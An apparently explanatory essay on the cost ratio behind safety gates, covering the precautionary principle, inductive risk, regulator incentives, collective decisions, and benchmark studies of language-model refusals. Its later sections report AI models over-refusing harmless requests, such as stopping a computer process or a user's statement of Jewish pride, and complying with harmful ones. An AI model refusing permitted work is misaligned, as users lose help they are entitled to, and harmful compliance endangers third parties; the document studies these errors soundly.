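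In other cases the danger is less speculative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) discusses Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to make generally available. The company said that Mythos was so much better at hacking that it could knock out software used by power plants, banks and armed forces. Because this describes a specific way the model could cause serious harm, it could satisfy even a version of the principle that requires good evidence. Withholding general release was also a milder response than banning the development of such models.

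Regulators could try to learn more before choosing between release and prohibition. A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale. Kaivanto favours sandboxes for specific uses of AI because they help reveal the cost ratio. But sandboxes are a poor fit for general-purpose models, Kaivanto thinks, because nobody can credibly identify the costs of error for a system with so many uses.

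### When blocking is also risky

Sunstein objects that the strongest versions of the principle are incoherent. Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against every risk also forbids the precautions it requires. For example, such a rule would forbid releasing a model because it could help attackers, and would also forbid withholding it because that could deprive hospitals of a defence against them.

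This objection doesn't affect the Rio version, which allows people to compare costs. Critics instead call weak versions like this one trivial, because nobody thinks precautions require certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that once uncertainty no longer excuses inaction, people still need a way to decide what to do.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a middle course in 2006 by applying the principle only where John Rawls's conditions for maximin are met. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find the possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters.

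These conditions could justify refusing detailed instructions for a biological weapon to someone merely curious. They don't fit Bostrom's patient, who cares greatly about the gain from surgery and isn't guaranteed an acceptable outcome without it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the restricted principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that ranking versions of the principle from weak to strong makes little sense.

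In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel answers Sunstein by requiring *proportionality*, which has two parts. First, a precaution must be consistent: the version of the principle used to justify it must not also forbid it. Second, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones. Suppose a plausible mechanism links releasing a model to a catastrophe, and no such mechanism links withholding it to one. A version of the principle aimed at catastrophes then forbids only the release. If limited access would prevent the catastrophe as well as a complete ban and costs less, the developer should choose limited access.

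### The dispute about coherence

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. As Boyer-Kassem explains it, the proof combines four conditions:

- **Precaution:** if two options could lead to equally bad disasters, choose the one less likely to do so, provided that the risks aren't negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
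- **Trade-offs:** if the prospects among ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the chance of a disaster makes up for it exactly.
- **Dominance:** don't prefer an option if another has outcomes at least as good in every circumstance.
- **Order:** preferences cover every pair of options and don't run in circles.

No one can satisfy all four conditions, mainly because the precaution and trade-off conditions conflict. Under the precaution condition, no ordinary benefit can justify a substantially higher chance of disaster, but under the trade-off condition, ordinary benefits can offset changes in that chance.

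Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. It requires a complete list of possible outcomes, which people often lack when they invoke precaution. Anyone who thinks some disasters are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits will also reject the trade-off condition.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that the precaution condition misrepresents the principle, because it compares only the most likely disaster under each option. Suppose that a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use either of two methods. One kills the team in a single scenario with a 20% probability. The other kills it in four scenarios, each with a probability of about 10%. Peterson's condition favours the second method, because its likeliest disaster has a lower probability, although the team is about twice as likely to die. (The probabilities are invented. Boyer-Kassem's version ranks the scenarios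 without giving numbers.)

Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that each of these objections can be met, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Despite this dispute, the choice for a gate is fairly clear. People who refuse all trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary costs can be consistent, but they must accept the consequences. People who allow trade-offs have to decide how much benefit is enough, so they need some view about R.

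### Ranking catastrophes first

Bartha and DesRoches took the first course in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*. Their *lexicographic* rule ranks options as a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then by the next if the first is the same. The rule is:

**choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and use ordinary costs only to break ties**

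Steel and Bartha's *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the rule to several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one could happen, the rule minimises their expected number. If a catastrophe would make everything afterwards irrelevant, as extinction would, the rule minimises the probability that one occurs.

Suppose each missed harm in the million-request example has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Setting A then has a catastrophe risk of about 10 in a million, setting B has a risk of 1 in a million, and closing the service has none. The lexicographic rule requires closing the service, however useful it is, unless closing it could also cause a catastrophe.

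This result would be less extreme if people ignored risks below a set limit. With a limit of 20 in a million, both settings would be acceptable, and the service could choose between them by comparing ordinary costs. But if the estimated risk from each missed harm rose from 1.9 to 2.1 in a million, A's total would rise from 19 to 21 in a million, which is over the limit. The service would then have to switch to B and block 46,000 more harmless requests, however costly those blocks were.

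Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, regards this sensitivity as a serious flaw. In one of the paper's examples, a government defines a catastrophe as a certain number of patients needing intensive care. It is about to keep the economy open when an unreliable expert predicts one more patient than the other experts do, enough to count as a catastrophe. Because the expert might be right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open.

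A vague limit creates a different problem, because each small increase in risk may seem worth its benefit until the government has moved from a clearly acceptable policy to a clearly catastrophic one. It would prefer each policy to the one before, yet prefer the first to the last, so its preferences would be circular. If it refuses to choose in the unclear cases, it may have no permissible option.

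Negligible risks can also add up. Stefánsson notes that a precautionary rule may allow each chemical in a set while forbidding the set as a whole, even if the chemicals don't interact. Similarly, a filter might allow any request whose chance of causing a catastrophe is below a limit of one in a million. It would then allow a million requests that each have a one in 10 billion chance, although their combined risk is about one in 10,000. Developers therefore have to decide whether the limit applies to a request, a user or the whole service.

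Defenders of the lexicographic rule call it a practical approximation for when probabilities and values are too uncertain to calculate expected cost. Stefánsson agrees that the rule may sometimes lead to better decisions in practice.

### When both errors may be catastrophic

Suppose that releasing a model has a 0.1% chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. Withholding it has a 0.2% chance of leaving defenders unable to stop a different attack, which would kill 100,000. Release then has 1,000 expected deaths and withholding has 200. The versions of the principle give conflicting advice:

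| Version | Choice |
|---|---|
| Avoid any risk of harm | None, because it forbids both options |
| Gardiner's restricted principle | None, because its conditions aren't met |
| Steel's, with a catastrophe defined as more than 500,000 deaths | Withhold |
| Steel's, counting only risks above 0.15% | Release |
| Lexicographic, counting both attacks as equal catastrophes | Release |
| Weak version combined with expected cost | Withhold |

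Steel's consistency requirement can produce an answer when both errors are dangerous, but here it allows two opposite answers. Raising the standard for the size of the harm rules out release, while raising the standard for its likelihood rules out withholding. Reviewers should set both standards before studying the model, because otherwise they could choose the ones that give the result they want.

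The lexicographic rule needs the least information. Reviewers would only have to know which option was more likely to lead to a catastrophe, while for an expected-cost calculation they would also have to know the size of each disaster and estimate how much the probabilities differ. But the rule treats 100,000 deaths and a million deaths as equally bad. If the reviewers defined a catastrophe as more than 100,000 deaths, only the attack that follows release would count, and under the rule they would withhold the model.

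## When the costs are disputed: whose losses count and who decides

Not knowing the cost ratio is a different problem from disagreeing about it. A chatbot provider may not know R because it has never measured how often attackers act on the answers they get, or how much a wrong refusal harms a user. Research can reduce that uncertainty. But people who accept the same figures may still disagree about how many wrongly refused students are as bad as one poisoning, and more data may not settle that disagreement because it is about values.

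Uncertainty about facts also comes in two kinds, which Manski separates. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. An *identification problem* stays the same size however large the sample is, and only better data can reduce it. Suppose a service traces 900 of 1,000 users who received answers about toxic chemicals and finds that 9 of them misused the answers. If it knows nothing about the other 100, the share of all 1,000 who misused the answers could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. The range would be just as wide if the service followed up a million users and lost track of one in ten. Tracing everyone would establish the exact share, but people could still disagree about how bad each misuse was.

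In Manski's division of labor, researchers list the states of the world that the evidence allows, and society decides how good or bad each outcome would be. At a review gate, specialists would estimate error rates and consequences, and someone else would decide how much weight each consequence gets. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether anyone can keep these two jobs separate.

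### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known argument that scientists can't avoid judging costs comes from a short 1953 essay by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that it is probable enough.
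3. How probable is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's examples came from factory inspection. The same evidence might justify accepting a batch of ball bearings for roller skates but not a batch of polio vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be far worse. Step 3 is the rule for known costs put into words, with R setting the threshold. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

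Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that value judgements enter long before the final verdict. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The 1990 review used new categories meant to make the classification clearer, but its seven pathologists still disagreed and settled the doubtful slides by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation.

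A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxins look safer than they may be, which exposes the public to more risk. Calling them all malignant may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved this, because other liver damage showed which slides came from the high-dose rats. Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves room for error, someone has to decide which error to risk, though she doesn't think values can replace evidence.

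People who label training data for a safety filter are in a similar position. If they mark borderline questions about explosives as harmful, the filter will give such questions a higher probability of harm, so the labellers have made the gate stricter before anyone sets its threshold.

### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first step. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, and neither accept nor reject it. A doctor might want a batch of polio vaccine for children, and a vet might want it for pet monkeys. No single verdict on the batch suits both, and using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for the monkeys. If the doctor and the vet are given a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

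Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. Critics say this leads to an endless regress of probabilities about probabilities. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this objection unpersuasive because the layers combine into a single probability. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, it counts as 2% for a single decision.

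Douglas's point about earlier choices is harder to answer, since a pathologist has to classify each growth. Henschen suggests reporting two limits, one with every borderline case counted as malignant and one with none. MacGillivray similarly recommends using several models and showing how far their results differ. Suppose a stricter filter would stop 5 clearly harmful requests and 20 borderline ones, but would also wrongly block 5,000 more requests. The break-even value of R is 1,000 if none of the borderline requests are harmful and 200 if all of them are. Someone who puts R at 2,000 should choose the stricter filter under either labelling. Only people whose R lies between 200 and 1,000 need to settle the labels.

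Douglas also argues that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes because the public treats their statements as authoritative. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, based on the form in which they must communicate their results. MacGillivray, by contrast, questions what authority scientists have to weigh social costs for everyone else, since they are unelected and do not represent the public.

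Jeffrey's division of labour works well when each user can choose a threshold, as the customers of a company that sells a safety classifier often can. It works less well when one decision affects everyone. If a company publishes a model's weights, everyone faces the same attackers, however much risk they would have accepted. Somebody has to choose one threshold for people who disagree, and Jeffrey's argument shows only that this person needn't be the scientist.

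Manski criticises Hempel, Rudner and other philosophers for assuming that a decision-maker must either accept or reject a hypothesis. A decision-maker can instead keep several hypotheses open and choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret across them. Manski proposes regret as the measure of inductive risk because it multiplies the chance of an error by the loss it causes. But the size of the loss still depends on values, so the method helps when facts are unknown but does not settle the dispute over how to weigh the losses.

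### When the reviewer bears only some of the costs

Whoever runs a gate rarely bears all the costs of its mistakes. If a regulator approves a drug that kills patients, journalists can name the victims and ask who signed the approval. If it rejects a drug that works, patients die of their disease, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. A reviewer who fears blame therefore has a reason to be too strict. The cost ratio that such a reviewer acts on is:

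**private R = society's R × (share of missed-harm costs the reviewer bears) / (share of false-block costs the reviewer bears)**

Suppose that R is 1,000 for society, and that the reviewer feels 1% of the cost of a missed harm but only 0.1% of the cost of a false block. The reviewer's private R is then 10,000. In the million-request example, the reviewer would choose setting B even though A is better for society, at an extra cost equal to 37,000 false blocks.

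Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States, have long accused it of this bias. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay attacking regulatory delay, cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that a law requiring proof that drugs work had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. But the costs of delay are sometimes visible. In GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, auditors for the US Congress complained that approval took 20 months on average and that other countries had approved some important drugs sooner.

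Organised patients can also put pressure on the regulator to avoid delay. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, describes work by Daniel Carpenter linking faster approval to media attention and to the wealth of patients' advocacy groups. Other studies it covers found that the FDA took less time to review drugs after companies began paying it fees. *Addressing Health Care Disparities* calls such fees a conflict of interest that leads regulators to approve drugs after minimal testing. Reviewers therefore face pressure in both directions, and the stronger pressure probably varies from drug to drug.

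### Testing the drug regulator's threshold

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compares the usual standard of evidence for drug trials with the one that would minimise expected harm to patients. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Approving a useless drug with side effects is a missed harm, and rejecting an effective one is a false block.

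Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in a working paper with the same title. They model a trial in which half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either has a modest benefit of fixed size or has no benefit and harmful side effects, and each possibility has a 50% chance. The cost of a false approval is 0.07 per patient for every disease, on a scale where 1 means death, based on US data about the harm done by medical treatment. The cost of a false rejection is the severity of the disease:

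**severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of patients)**

The model also includes harm during the trial. Volunteers may be taking a harmful drug, and a longer trial delays a good drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo then find the combination of trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected cost. The table shows results for seven of the 25 deadly diseases they studied, with R calculated as 0.07 divided by the severity.

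| Disease | Severity | R | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 0.16 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% |

The best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for five. The 2019 version gives best rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The calculation can also start from a false-approval rate and solve for R. A conventional trial with a 2.5% false-approval rate is the best design only if R is between about 1.8 and 4, depending on the trial's size. In the model, R is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer.

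This is good evidence against using one threshold for every disease, but weaker evidence that fear of blame makes reviewers too strict. The 2.5% figure is a convention, which Montazerhodjat and Lo trace to quality control in manufacturing, and in their model it is too lenient for diabetes.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best false-approval rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Much of that increase occurs because the optimal trial would also be smaller. If the number of patients stayed the same, the rate would rise only to about 33%. A lenient threshold could also attract weaker drugs. If only 10% of the candidates worked, the best rate would be about 4%.

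A more serious objection is that the model equates the harm of wrongly rejecting an effective drug with the whole burden of the disease, but few drugs remove all of that burden. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, R would be about 1 and the best false-approval rate would be about 3.5%, close to the existing standard.

The model also assumes that patients' loss from a false approval is fixed, though it depends on how soon someone discovers the mistake. At a workshop described in *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access*, regulators said the studies meant to confirm an early approval sometimes run late. One reason is that patients may not want to risk receiving a placebo once they can get the drug.

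The FDA has moved only part of the way towards this approach. It has drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods as the main evidence that a drug works, but the first design method the draft proposes is to calibrate the false-approval rate, which keeps the error cap (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

### When the developer runs the gate

A company that reviews its own model may have the opposite bias, because it earns money from serving harmless requests while other people suffer most of the harm from dangerous ones. Suppose the company bears half the cost of each false block, through lost sales, and 1% of the cost of each missed harm. If society's R is 1,000, the company's private R is 20. The company would then minimize its own costs by having no gate, but society's losses would equal those from 100,000 false blocks per million requests, compared with 14,000 under setting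 A.

Making the company pay for more of the harm would correct this. It needn't pay for all of it, because its private ratio equals society's once it bears the same share of both costs. Neither lawsuits nor publicity will have much effect unless investigators can trace an attack to a particular model. If they can, bad publicity may push a developer towards the strictness of a regulator who fears blame.

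Competition adds a risk even when every developer has the right values, because the least cautious reviewer can effectively decide for everyone. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is 41%.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Some people would give missed harms extra weight even if the losses were equal, because they think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, rescuers hurrying to save five people may leave a sixth to die elsewhere, but they may not drive over someone trapped on the road to reach the five in time, although one person dies and five live in both cases. In an earlier pair of cases by the philosopher James Rachels, the distinction seems not to matter. One man drowns his young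 cousin for an inheritance. Another, with the same motive, watches his cousin slip in the bath and drown, and does nothing. If the two are equally bad, something other than the distinction between doing and allowing may explain Foot's examples.

Anyone who accepts the distinction must still ask who is doing what at a particular gate. When a company's model writes out instructions for a poison, the company contributes to the harm, although the poisoner does the worst of it. When the model refuses a student, the company usually only withholds help. This difference could justify a developer in weighting missed harms more heavily than false blocks. A government that forbids a company to sell a drug to a dying patient is stopping someone else from helping, so the same moral principle could give extra weight to its false blocks.

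The distinction doesn't determine how large the extra weight should be. In the million-request example with R at 1,000, B is the better setting only for someone who thinks doing harm is more than about five times as bad as allowing an equal harm. A reviewer who wants such a multiplier should state it separately from R, like Tetenov's weight K, because it reflects a wish not to take part in the harm rather than the size of the damage.

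The wish not to take part in harm matters most when refusing prevents very little of it. If a poisoner could easily find the same instructions elsewhere, blocking the request prevents almost no harm, so the expected-cost rule gives little reason to block it. Someone who objects to taking part may still refuse. That position is consistent, but the loss falls on the harmless users whom the gate also blocks.

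### Ways to settle the dispute

Suppose five groups have a say in the million-request service, and they put R at 200, 1,000, 3,000, 8,000 and 50,000. The first step could be to publish these ratios next to the break-even ratio of 5,110. The three groups with ratios below 5,110 should favour setting A, and the other two should favour B. If all five ratios had been between 44 and 5,110, A would have suited every group despite their disagreement. Publishing the ratios also keeps value judgements out of the risk estimates, where MacGillivray objects to their informal influence.

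The groups still need a way to choose, and reasonable procedures give different answers:

| Procedure | Choice |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A |
| Average of the five ratios (12,440) | B |
| Smallest total loss, counted in false blocks | B |
| Smallest total loss, counted in missed harms | A |
| Unanimous agreement on the best setting | None |

A majority vote follows the group in the middle, whose ratio is 3,000, because groups with lower ratios join it against stricter settings and groups with higher ratios join it against laxer ones. A group therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If the strictest group claimed that R was 5 million, the middle ratio would still be 3,000, whereas the average would rise to about a million, and a threshold based on it would force the service to close. But whoever decides which groups vote can change which one is in the middle.

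A vote also ignores how much each group would lose. Adding up the losses may be fairer, but the result depends on the unit. Measured in false blocks, the two stricter groups lose 430,000 under A and the other three lose about 100,000 under B, so B has the smaller loss. Measured in missed harms, the losses are 11 under A and 264 under B, so A does. Averages of cost ratios have the same problem, and people who disagree about both costs have no neutral unit.

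Votes are less suitable for questions of fact. In the dioxin study, the votes of as few as four of the seven pathologists could settle what a slide showed, and the published article called this a consensus. Reporting how they split would have given regulators a better idea of the uncertainty.

Bargaining avoids the problem of units when the groups have more than one thing to decide. Suppose two groups must choose between A and B twice, once for a million chemistry requests and once for a million cybersecurity requests. The error rates and base rate are the same for both topics.

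| | R for chemistry | R for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient group | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Strict group | 50,000 | 6,000 |

The lenient group prefers A for both topics and the strict group prefers B for both. They could agree on B for chemistry and A for cybersecurity. Compared with getting its own way, the lenient group would lose the equivalent of 10,000 false blocks and the strict group 8,000. If half the users instead got A on both topics and the other half got B, the lenient group would lose 23,500 and the strict group 206,000. Each group does better under the trade than under the split by its own standards, so nobody has to compare one group's losses with the other's.

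But bargaining leaves out anyone who doesn't take part, such as future victims of an attack. It also favours whoever does best if the talks fail. A company that can keep its preferred threshold until everyone agrees has little reason to compromise.

Delegation gives the choice to a body with recognised authority. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, carers, drug companies and policymakers, should estimate the costs of both errors for the FDA. To stop any one party from manipulating the process, the board would only advise FDA officials, who would make every decision. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* notes that regulators can act for the public only if they know what the public prefers, and the board would help with this. Delegation fails if the parties don't accept the delegate. A developer and a government may disagree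 about how strict a model's safeguards should be, as Anthropic and the US government did in 2026.

The most cautious approach is to adopt only what every group's ratio supports. All five groups prefer A to having no gate, and all five prefer B to closing the service, so they can reject both extremes without agreeing on R. They can't choose between A and B this way, and requiring unanimity would keep whichever setting was already in place.

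A better classifier could reduce the disagreement. Suppose engineers develop a setting that catches 97% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones. It beats both A and B for anyone whose R is between about 860 and 20,000. The groups at 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 would all prefer it to their earlier choices without having to change their minds about R.

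## Measuring over-refusal and missed harm in language models

People who have agreed on a cost ratio still need to know how often a gate makes each mistake. *Over-refusal* is a false block in which a language model declines a harmless request. Researchers measure it by sending a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting the refusals. To measure missed harm, they send harmful prompts and count how often the model helps, which they call *harmful compliance*. A person or a second language model, known as a judge, classifies each answer.

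*XSTest* (2023), an early test set, contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, along with harmful ones for contrast. One of the harmless prompts asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Several leading models refused many such prompts, apparently because the models were too sensitive to certain words. Changing a model's general instructions changed how much it refused, but not reliably enough to avoid both refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones.

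*OR-Bench* (2024) automated prompt writing. It counts a response as over-refusal if the model doesn't help when a safe, plausible and helpful answer is possible. For example, it would be over-refusal not to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain that a language model wrote the prompts from a list of toxic words, and several other models checked that they were harmless. This produced about 80,000 prompts, far more than people could have written by hand, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the models that checked them.

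### An audit of both errors

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both errors in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The paper gives the number of models as 21, but its full results list 22. Besides XSTest and OR-Bench, it used ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, and BOLD, which consists mostly of harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. Two language models judged more than 7 million answers. The table shows some of the OR-Bench results.

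| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-32B made fewer errors of both kinds than Llama-3-8B, so it was better at telling the harmful prompts in this set from the harmless ones, regardless of how strict each model was. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B might differ only in strictness, since each made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

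If models differed only in strictness, those that refused more harmless prompts would help with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03) and concluded that a model's refusal rate is essentially no use for predicting how often it will help with harmful requests. But that result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model with high rates of both errors. Without it, the correlation in their OR-Bench results is about −0.38, so among the other models, the stricter ones did tend to help with fewer harmful requests. With so few models, even this could be chance.

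A buyer would do better to test a particular model than to judge it by its family. The paper also argues that models from the same family stay similarly strict from one generation to the next, and its main example of a strict family is Llama. But Llama-3.3-70B refused very few harmless OR-Bench prompts and helped with more than 4% of the harmful ones.

A model can score 0% on OR-Bench's harmful prompts and still sometimes help with harmful requests. Judging by the paper's confidence intervals, the benchmark has only about 650 harmful prompts, so a model that helped with 0.4% of such requests would have about a 7% chance of scoring 0%.

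The two judges agreed closely about over-refusal (correlation 0.99) but much less about harmful compliance (0.36). On ToxiGen, one judge labeled 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful prompts as harmful, and the other labeled 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help. One author checked 50 disagreements by hand and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, so they can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case.

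Averages also hide large differences between groups of users. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### Harmless in context

Sometimes a prompt is harmless only because of what came before it. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built 30 scenarios, such as a debate in an ethics course, and wrote 20 prompts for each. Every prompt was safe within its scenario, but many would have been unsafe on their own. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered more than 60% of the prompts on average, while Qwen2-VL, a model that also handles images, refused about 70%.

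DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 4% of single harmless prompts, and Qwen2-VL refused 27%. (The paper's text gives 57% for Qwen2-VL, but its results by type of prompt come to 27%.) Qwen2-VL also refused more of the harmful prompts, 91% compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1, as one would expect if it were simply stricter.

The higher refusal rates in conversations may partly reflect how the test worked. After the first prompt, each model received only the new prompt and up to four of its own previous answers. It no longer had the description of the scenario that made the prompt safe, so some refusals may have been reasonable.

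### Recent figures from developers

AI companies publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The company tested the models through its API with no added instructions, and also with the instructions it uses on its own website.

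| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmful answers, API | Harmless refused, website | Harmful answers, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 5.33% | 0.34% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 3.66% | 0.47% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 3.33% | 1.54% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.06% | 0.59% | 0.46% |

For all four models, the website's instructions reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal, much as lowering a threshold would. The grading of harmful answers was deliberately strict. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely, which counted against it.

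These tests left out the separate safety filters that Anthropic runs in production, so users may see more false blocks than the table suggests. The table also doesn't cover Claude 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that model's system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Results can also differ by subject. Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool and found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

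OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and refuses fewer legitimate ones. The card shows the comparison in a chart but gives no over-refusal percentage in its text. OpenAI built its main safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. These rates therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures.

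### From a test set to real traffic

Test sets often overstate how many harmless requests a model refuses, because their designers look for prompts that models are likely to refuse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes only prompts that at least one of several models refused. On average, one group of models refused 40% of the prompts in FalseReject, 12% in XSTest and 6% in OR-Bench, although all of these prompts were supposed to be harmless.

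Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts on a test like these, an error rate of 5%. In real traffic, suppose that only one harmless request in 200 looks this dangerous, and that the model refuses one in 10,000 of the others. Out of a million harmless requests:

- 5,000 look dangerous, and the model refuses 250 of them.
- 995,000 look ordinary, and the model refuses about 100 of them.

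The total is about 350 refusals, or 0.035%, less than a hundredth of the rate on the test. Setting B in the million-request example also has a 5% error rate, but on ordinary traffic, so it blocks about 50,000 harmless requests. A similar gap may explain why Anthropic set looser limits for its Constitutional Classifiers on OR-Bench than on longer real conversations.

The rate can be much higher for people who work on sensitive subjects. If half of a toxicologist's questions look dangerous, the model in this example would refuse about 2.5% of all the toxicologist's questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one general collection to a less capable model, while another tester reported that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

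The choice of harmless prompts can change which model looks better. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the error rates on OR-Bench hold for real traffic. Llama-3-8B then has a lower total cost than DeepSeek-R1-7B only if R is above about 3,700. But on BOLD's more ordinary prompts, Llama refused 2.8%, compared with 11.12% on OR-Bench, and DeepSeek refused none. If BOLD's refusal rates are used for harmless requests instead, the break-even value of R falls to about 950. Someone who thinks R is 2,000 would therefore choose DeepSeek using OR-Bench's rates and Llama using BOLD's.

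### Disputed labels and unequal harms

Even if a test set had the same mix of prompts as real traffic, someone would still have to decide which prompts were harmless. Yuan and colleagues label a question about the chemical composition of sarin gas as safe, and a question about whether society should allow gene editing to enhance intelligence as unsafe outside its scenario. Many people would reverse those labels. A model that answered both questions would make one error under either set of labels, but on a different question.

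Zhang and colleagues asked human annotators to label their test prompts and selected those that looked sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. Without that context, refusing the same prompt might be a mistake for one user and correct for another.

An error rate also counts every mistake equally. Under the earlier cost ratios, an insult does as much harm as 2 false blocks, and serious help with a weapon does as much as 1,000. A model that writes five insults and gives one set of weapon instructions therefore makes fewer errors than a model that writes ten insults, but does harm equal to 1,010 false blocks rather than 20. False blocks vary in cost too. To set a threshold from test results, a developer needs separate error rates for different subjects and a cost for each.

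### Outcomes that nobody observes

Somebody has already decided which prompts in a test set are harmful, but the operator of a live service often never learns which requests were. If the operator blocks a request, it can't observe what the user would have done with the answer, just as a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Reviewers can read a blocked request and guess the user's intention, but they have no outcome to check the guess against.

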